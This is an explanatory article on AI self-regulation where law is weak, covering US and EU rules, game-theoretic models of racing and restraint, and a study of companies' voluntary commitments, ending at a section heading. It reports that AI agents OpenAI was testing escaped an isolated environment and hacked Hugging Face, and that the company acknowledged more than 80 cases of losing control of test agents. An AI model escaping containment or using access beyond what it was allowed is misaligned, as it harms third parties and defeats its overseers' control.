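# Self-regulation of AI when the law is weak, and what restraint costs those who practise it

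## What is self-regulation of AI, and why does so much depend on it?

Self-regulation of AI means setting limits on one's own work with artificial intelligence when no law requires them. Companies, professions and individuals can all practise it. The limits may concern what to build, how quickly to build it, whom to sell it to, or which tasks to hand over to AI. Most of the public argument is about frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

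Self-regulation of AI happens at four levels. Rival companies can sign a pact, as six did in September 2026 when they agreed to a White House accord on audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company can adopt its own policy, as OpenAI did when it announced tighter limits on internet access during its tests after AI agents it was testing broke into another firm's systems in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A profession or workplace can make a rule for its members, as when a newspaper forbids its reporters to publish AI-written text. And one person can refuse to take part, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he quit Anthropic with a public warning (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*,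 2026).

Self-regulation and law partly overlap. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, to a government or to the public, that no law enforces directly, but a court may still treat a false promise as deception. A law may also require a company to have limits and let the company choose them. The more the law leaves open, the more depends on self-regulation, and it leaves a great deal open in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

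### Federal law in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the old order and undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

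The revocation removed less binding law than the dispute over it might suggest. Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, pointed out before Trump took office that Biden's approach was already mostly "soft law", meaning guidance and incentives for companies to govern themselves. Werbach expected "industry self-regulation" to become the catchphrase of the next four years. His forecast has held up well. In September 2026, Duball reported that the country would keep a self-regulatory framework.

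Republicans in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI instead of the federal government. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill, but it never became law (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Six months later its supporters were circulating new wording (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to erase a state's law (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

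Congress does have that power, and some members have proposed using it in exchange for a federal standard. A draft bill of June 2026, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, and Duball described Congress as at an impasse. That may change, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard could follow.

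Trump set out his position in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bloomberg's report, published in Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), quotes him as saying "We oppose any form of robust regulation". Agence France-Presse's report, published in Hürriyet Daily News as *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), has "globalist regulation" in the same sentence. The wording affects the meaning, because "globalist" points to international rules and "robust" to strict rules of any origin. But both versions go on to reject anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, and Trump had been opposing federal legislation for months, so his position at home does not depend on which word he used. In the same speech he acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" which needed careful management.

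### What California requires

The states have gone further, and California has gone the furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law centres on safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which model capabilities call for which precautions. Several developers were already publishing them voluntarily.

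Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, put it into practice and post it conspicuously on its website (bill digest, CalMatters). The framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks (Latham & Watkins). The developer must also update it every year and send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, gives whistleblowers some protection, and sets civil penalties for violations.

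SB 53 requires a company to write down and follow a framework for managing risk, but largely leaves the company to set the limits and decide which precautions a dangerous capability calls for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the legislature left the design of risk management to the companies because they hold much of the technical expertise. It also required them to disclose the evidence behind that design and gave public bodies the job of checking. How detailed a framework must be was still an open question in November 2026, which matters because a vague framework is hard to violate.

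In July 2026, AI agents (software that carries out tasks with limited human direction) that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the first serious test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, and state officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, said Newsom should have signed it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting,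 and any gap in California's law may well reappear in them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

### What the European AI Act requires now

The European Union has the most extensive AI statute of any Western government, and it covers American companies that do business there. The statute takes effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of the later ones. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

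| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins for the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
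| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and judging credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The second row matters most for frontier developers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply. Even here, much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. The Commission recommends the code as a practical way to comply, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied.

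The delay affected the rules for high-risk uses, most of which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. One official reason was that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were to follow. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, dismissed the changes as largely cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said Brussels had bought itself time. Until December 2027, an employer in Europe who uses AI to sort job applications must follow data-protection and discrimination law but not yet the AI Act's rules for that use, so any further checks the employer puts on the tool are self-regulation.

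### Broken promises and general law

Much of the law that applies to AI doesn't mention it. For example, Werbach notes that a résumé-screening tool that disadvantages women can breach ordinary discrimination law. The general law most relevant to self-regulation is the law on deception, because it can give a voluntary promise legal consequences that its maker did not intend.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces a statute that forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, it has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In one such case, in 2024, the commission alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised its product as a robot lawyer, had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, agreeing to pay $193,000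 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The commission can use the same reasoning against a developer that advertises safety precautions it does not take. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order, and the company faces penalties if it violates that order. Enforcement also depends on the will to use this power. In September 2026, when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the commission.

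States have similar statutes. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. He says the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. According to Xinhua, he is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That is little to a company of OpenAI's size, so his requests for binding court orders and the surrender of profits are more serious threats. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered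 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Prosecutors can more easily use deception law against a company that breaks its promises than against one that makes none, which is an awkward side effect of the law. Nuisance and unfairness claims partly correct this because they cover conduct as well as words. SB 53 also helps, because a large developer in California can no longer choose to publish nothing.

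### The case for light regulation

Supporters of light regulation say that strict rules would stifle a young industry. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that they could kill it "just as it's taking off". Supporters also say the United States is in a race with China in which, as Trump puts it, "whoever wins AI wins". And they argue that rules written too early fit the technology badly. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this point in September 2026, when he said that advances in AI had made the House's own earlier proposals obsolete.

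Abiri disputes the first two arguments. On innovation, he replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and so attract investment. On the race, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that a lead that shrinks so quickly is not worth permanent sacrifices of safety. But if a rival is only months behind, a pause of a few months could lose the lead, which is what supporters of speed fear. The argument about timing is harder to dismiss. Ziosi concedes that premature rules can entrench policies that do not work, but warns that delay leaves people exposed, and defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter law. Werbach sees real value in self-regulation but still wants government sanctions behind it, because some companies will ignore private rules and gain an advantage over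 those that keep them.

### Weak regulation and discouraged regulation

Where AI regulation is weak, nobody compels a company to show restraint, and the government is indifferent to whether it does. A government that discourages regulation may also press companies to abandon restraint, by criticising them publicly, withdrawing contracts or taking legal action. Restraint is then harder to keep up, because the company faces pressure from the state as well as from its competitors.

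The United States in 2026 had something of both. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly supported a coordinated slowdown in September, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never materialise. His adviser David Sacks and others said that Coxon had coordinated his resignation with nonprofit groups hostile to the industry, which Coxon denied. Romoser and colleagues concluded that government support for a slowdown was in doubt. These were only statements, and nobody ordered a company to speed up, but the Pentagon did act against Anthropic, labelling it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Yet the administration also praised the companies' "self-policing" and asked them to accept auditors and internal controls. It objected to restraint that would slow development or restrict the government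 as a customer, and much less to restraint in how a company tests and monitors its models.

The law can discourage restraint even without a push from the White House. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a pact to slow down can look like such an agreement. Within days of the executives' statements, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could hurt their paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). A company that slows down without consulting its rivals does not run that risk.

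## Why does holding back cost the one who does it?

A company that slows down on its own may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Anthropic has given a similar reason for withdrawing a promise to pause.

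Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by not doing so. A small game shows how both can be true.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back (for example, by testing a model for longer before building the next one) or press on. The numbers are their payoffs, with A's first, and higher is better.

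| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by pressing on. If B presses on, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing on. So whatever B does, A does better by pressing on. B faces the same choice, so both press on and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

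Holding back always lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3, from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4. It therefore increases the two companies' combined payoff by 2, but the company that holds back gets none of the benefit.

Now suppose that pressing on carries a penalty, *f*. A then gets 4 − *f* or 1 − *f* by pressing on, compared with 3 or 0 by holding back. Holding back is better in both cases if *f* is greater than 1. The penalty could be a fine or a lost contract, as long as it exceeds what a company gives up by holding back. Both companies then hold back, and each gets 3 without being penalised. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a law that binds both it and its rivals. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago makes this point about AI companies in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

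A developer that continues while another holds back is a free rider, because it benefits from the other's restraint without practising any. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik compares such companies to subway passengers who don't pay because enough other people do. He was writing about the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Nobody could enforce the pause, and a lab that ignored it could have gained an advantage over those that complied.

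### What changes when the game repeats

Developers face this choice again with each new model, and a company that doesn't hold back today may be worse off for it later. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. The weight is low if the company is impatient or thinks the race may soon be over.

Suppose each company holds back until the other presses on, and then presses on for ever. If both keep to this, each gets

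3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A company that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

For a company, holding back is at least as good as breaking its word when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. A company therefore has reason to keep its word if it cares about the next round at least a third as much as this one.

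That result assumes that the other company sees the breach at once and responds in the next round. If it notices nothing for two rounds, the cheating company gets 4 twice before its payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ²) + δ², which simplifies to δ² ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.58. If the breach stays hidden for six rounds, the minimum rises to about 0.83. Slow detection therefore makes restraint harder to sustain even if the companies' motives stay the same, and a promise is weaker when outsiders can't check it.

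Under this arrangement, one false alarm would end cooperation for good, so in practice companies would need a way to forgive mistakes. It is also stable for both companies never to stop, because neither gains by being the only one to do so.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a more realistic version, in which two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can't sustain restraint at all if this risk is low enough, but if it is high enough they can, even when they see each other's progress late, because pressing on is too dangerous to be worth it.

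Monitoring matters between those extremes. Fudenberg and Koh suppose a firm sees its rival's model only when the rival releases it. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a firm that secretly races for a year builds a lead worth six months of work at full speed. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it can't undo that lead. So restraint lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the frontier AI evaluation organisation METR, inside companies to report on unreleased models.

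Faster detection doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop only once and can't be sure that their rival would ever stop. A firm that will quickly learn if its rival stops may prefer to wait for that news before stopping itself. When both firms are only moderately sure of each other, some improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, though further improvement restores it.

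### A race in which safety is the price of speed

In the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

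A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as rivals become more numerous or more hostile. It rises with μ, because skill then matters more to the result and cutting corners gains less.

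Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
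| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams in the race usually mean more danger, but not when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Surprisingly, knowing more about a rival can make a team less careful. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team with no information has to choose a level of safety that suits the average case. When every team has full information, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a large enough lead can take every precaution.

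Seeing more of a rival's work made restraint easier in the repeated game but makes it harder in Armstrong and colleagues' race, because that race happens only once. A team that learns its rival is close can't punish or reward what the rival does next, as it could in a repeated game. A report on a rival's unreleased models could reassure a company that the rival is keeping a promise, but it could also alarm the company by showing how small its lead is.

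Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would harm it more than help it. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

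In their model, a single company can also do more than it can in the simple game. If one firm convinces its rivals that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, because they have less to fear from falling behind. The firm's commitment has to be believable, so a promise it can quietly drop isn't enough.

### When cooperation is rational

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that competition can push companies to cut safety, but argue that this is not inevitable. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper defines cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, while companies still compete on everything else.

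Their test is whether a company expects to do better by cooperating, given the probability *p* it assigns to its rival cooperating. In the game above, A expects 3*p* from holding back and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from pressing on. Pressing on is better by 1 however much A trusts B, so trust alone can't solve the problem.

But the payoffs can change. Suppose customers desert a developer that presses on alone, and it gets 2 instead of 4. A now expects only *p* + 1 from pressing on, so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/2. If a company that holds back alone also gets 0.5 instead of 0, *p* only has to be above 1/3. Askell and colleagues name five things that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss for a company that holds back alone, a smaller reward for exploiting that company's restraint, and a worse result when everyone presses on.

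The changed payoffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each company wants to hold back if the other holds back and to press on if the other presses on. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is also a trust dilemma because winning would be so dangerous.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how dangerous a technology must be for mutual restraint to be better for a developer than building it alone. In this calculation, winning is worth W, a disaster is worth −D, and the status quo, in which nobody builds the technology, is worth 0. A developer that builds it alone causes a disaster with probability *q*, so it expects (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, which is below zero when *q* is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is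 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

This is a good reply to the claim that racing is always rational, but it proves less than the essay's title suggests. Each developer's choice depends on its own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts *q* at 1 per cent and one that puts it at 20 per cent may be playing different games, and the cautious one has good reason to doubt that the other will stop. Even when they agree on the risk, each does better by pressing on if it expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer that presses on because it fears its rivals will race can help to cause that race.

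An experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond more to their rivals than to the danger itself. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

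Players took unsafe steps about as often at 60 per cent as at 90, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a further analysis, 338 players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they had fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned that analysis, so the pattern needs confirming. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

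### What a company can gain by holding back

In most industries, a company that cuts safety to save time also faces penalties. Customers pay less for products they think are unsafe, and accidents lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation. In 2026, the Hugging Face hack led to a lawsuit from California against OpenAI. Askell and colleagues think such pressures are the most likely reason that drug companies, for example, don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain by reaching the market early.

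They also think the pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complicated model is, and may find out only after something has gone wrong. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, so it doesn't reduce sales. A company can't pay for more damage than it can afford, so it has less reason to worry about the worst accidents. Customers' trust therefore gives companies more reason to prevent frequent, visible failures than a rare catastrophe.

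Restraint may also help a company recruit. Skilled researchers are scarce, and Askell and colleagues note that technology workers have shown how much they care about the social effects of what they build. A company known for caution could attract some of them and keep them longer. But other researchers want to work on the most capable models, so a company that fell far behind might lose as many people as it gained.

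Being first may matter less than the race models assume. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and will know more about the market and the law. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they describe their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also doubt that the race has an end point. If it has none, a company that loses a few months can catch up later.

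A developer with a secure lead gives up less by being cautious, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is the most awkward reason for restraint, because every developer can use it to justify going faster now. If several race to get far enough ahead to be careful, perhaps none will gain a secure lead.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A law can make restraint worthwhile by penalising companies that don't hold back, but it has to be strong enough and apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that then adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and they share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

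In their basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but the developer can now stop adding safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The developer's share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves a cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

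A stronger rule for both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, each adds 0.5. Safety is then twice as high as it was without regulation, and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A private promise couldn't achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would gain by adding less than it promised. Under the law, each company can rely on the other to do its part.

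Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind will backfire whenever costs take a similar form and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance anyway. A rule that applies only to the developer doesn't backfire in their model. That counts in favour of laws aimed at developers, such as California's SB 53, although that law sets no fixed level of safety. The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can increase. In practice, a firm that makes hospital software may be unable to repair a dangerous flaw in the AI model it buys, so a developer that left safety work to specialists could do more damage than these numbers imply.

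### Why refusing is harder for one worker

A person who limits their own use of AI faces a similar problem, involving many more people. Suppose AI lets everyone in an office of 100 people produce more, and the employer responds by raising everyone's targets. A worker who refuses to speed up loses 1 unit, perhaps through a worse performance review. The refusal also slows the rise in targets, which is worth 0.05 units to each person, or 5 in total. The worker is therefore 0.95 units worse off. Yet if all 100 refused, each would lose 1 unit and gain 5.

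If refusing costs one person *c* and brings a total benefit *b*, shared equally among *n* people including the refuser, the refuser gains only when *b*/*n* is greater than *c*. In this example, the office would need to have fewer than five people. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, applies the same reasoning to labour markets and AI development. As the number of people or companies grows, each one gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own restraint. In his formal model, which is about working hours, competing firms under certain conditions use higher productivity to expand output, even though the firms and their workers would all be better off if every firm held back.

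Repeating the game does little to help a lone worker who refuses to use AI. Two developers can watch each other and punish a breach, but one worker in a hundred can't credibly threaten the other ninety-nine, who may never notice the refusal. A union or a professional rule can change this by making many people hold back together, while an employer can make matters worse by requiring staff to use AI tools. Some benefits go to the person who refuses, such as keeping a skill in practice or avoiding blame for a machine's mistake. If these outweigh what the worker loses by refusing, the worker has reason to refuse whatever anyone else does.

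The gap between cost and benefit is even wider for an engineer who refuses to work on a model they consider dangerous. They may lose their salary and their shares in the company, while any reduction in the risk of catastrophe benefits everyone alive. If a colleague takes over the work, the risk may not fall at all.

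## Do companies keep the promises they make to governments?

A shared promise could reduce the disadvantage of restraint, as long as each company can trust the others to keep it. AI companies have signed at least four such pacts since 2023: two with the White House, one at a security conference in Munich and one at a summit in Seoul. They have kept many of these promises, particularly the ones that fit what they were already doing. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies have kept many of the others.

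### The eight promises of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The commitments stayed in place when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

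Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The commitments don't state what a company must do to fulfil them, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and wrote a test for each. With 16 companies, that made 480 yes-or-no judgements.

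Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion, and attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

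For example, the companies promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. This included limiting access to staff whose jobs require it. To get the point for this indicator, a company had to state publicly that it restricts access to the weights themselves, since rules about access to code or data didn't count. OpenAI and Microsoft passed because both described a secure research environment with access controls. Anthropic's policy mentioned tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they covered the weights, so it got no point. It passed the other two tests on weight security and so scored 67 per cent for that commitment. Amazon also got no point for limiting access, because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

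Companies scored 52 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The average scores for the eight commitments varied even more than most companies' totals.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
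|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images or make them traceable | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Study and reduce risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models, meaning attack them to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
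| Protect model weights | 17% |

The 17 per cent average for weight security is based on 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. One version of the paper also has a table that gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave ten companies at zero. Both averages are poor, but silence is easiest to excuse on this measure, because a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Still, at least one company passed each of the three tests, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

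All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company passed the test for helping citizens understand the technology. This roughly fits the idea that companies keep the promises that require the least sacrifice. An exception is that eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, even though these are fairly cheap and companies have good reason to publicise them.

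### How much the scores prove

A low score means a company hasn't published proof that it kept its promises, though it may have kept them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required publication. A company could have fulfilled the other seven in private and scored close to zero on them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but think it fair to judge such prominent public promises on public evidence.

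Some of the high scores are too generous. A company that doesn't make audio or images automatically got all four points for labelling them. Without those points, Anthropic falls only from 80 to 77 per cent, but Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, falls from 37 to 27. The eight companies that do make audio or images average 84 per cent on labelling, which is still the best-kept promise among them.

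Vague wording also makes a promise easy to keep. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children. Meta got this point for working with two child-protection organisations, although its platforms encrypt messages end to end, which makes it impossible to detect child sexual abuse in them. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for steps towards a commitment even if it was also doing something that worked against that commitment.

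The promise to reward people who report flaws is just as loose. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for reports of some flaws but not of jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. He thought even a scheme with many such exclusions arguably complied. He also said OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment for the end of that year. OpenAI may have widened its scheme in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards.

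A yes-or-no score can't measure how well a company did something, either. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, based on its model o1. A few months before o1, according to a *Washington Post* article that Transformer cites, the company had rushed through its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, in a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release.

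The biggest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show what the companies would have done without the promises. The seven that signed first scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the extra two months probably explain little of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. So the scores may partly measure which companies cared about safety, or had the staff to document it, before anyone asked them to sign. Comparing the companies' behaviour before and after signing, or with that of similar companies that never signed, would better test whether the promises changed anything.

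The companies have largely assessed their own compliance, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with their assessments. Meta, for instance, said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. They viewed more favourably a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken. The page doesn't prove that those steps were good enough, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

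### The Munich accord on elections

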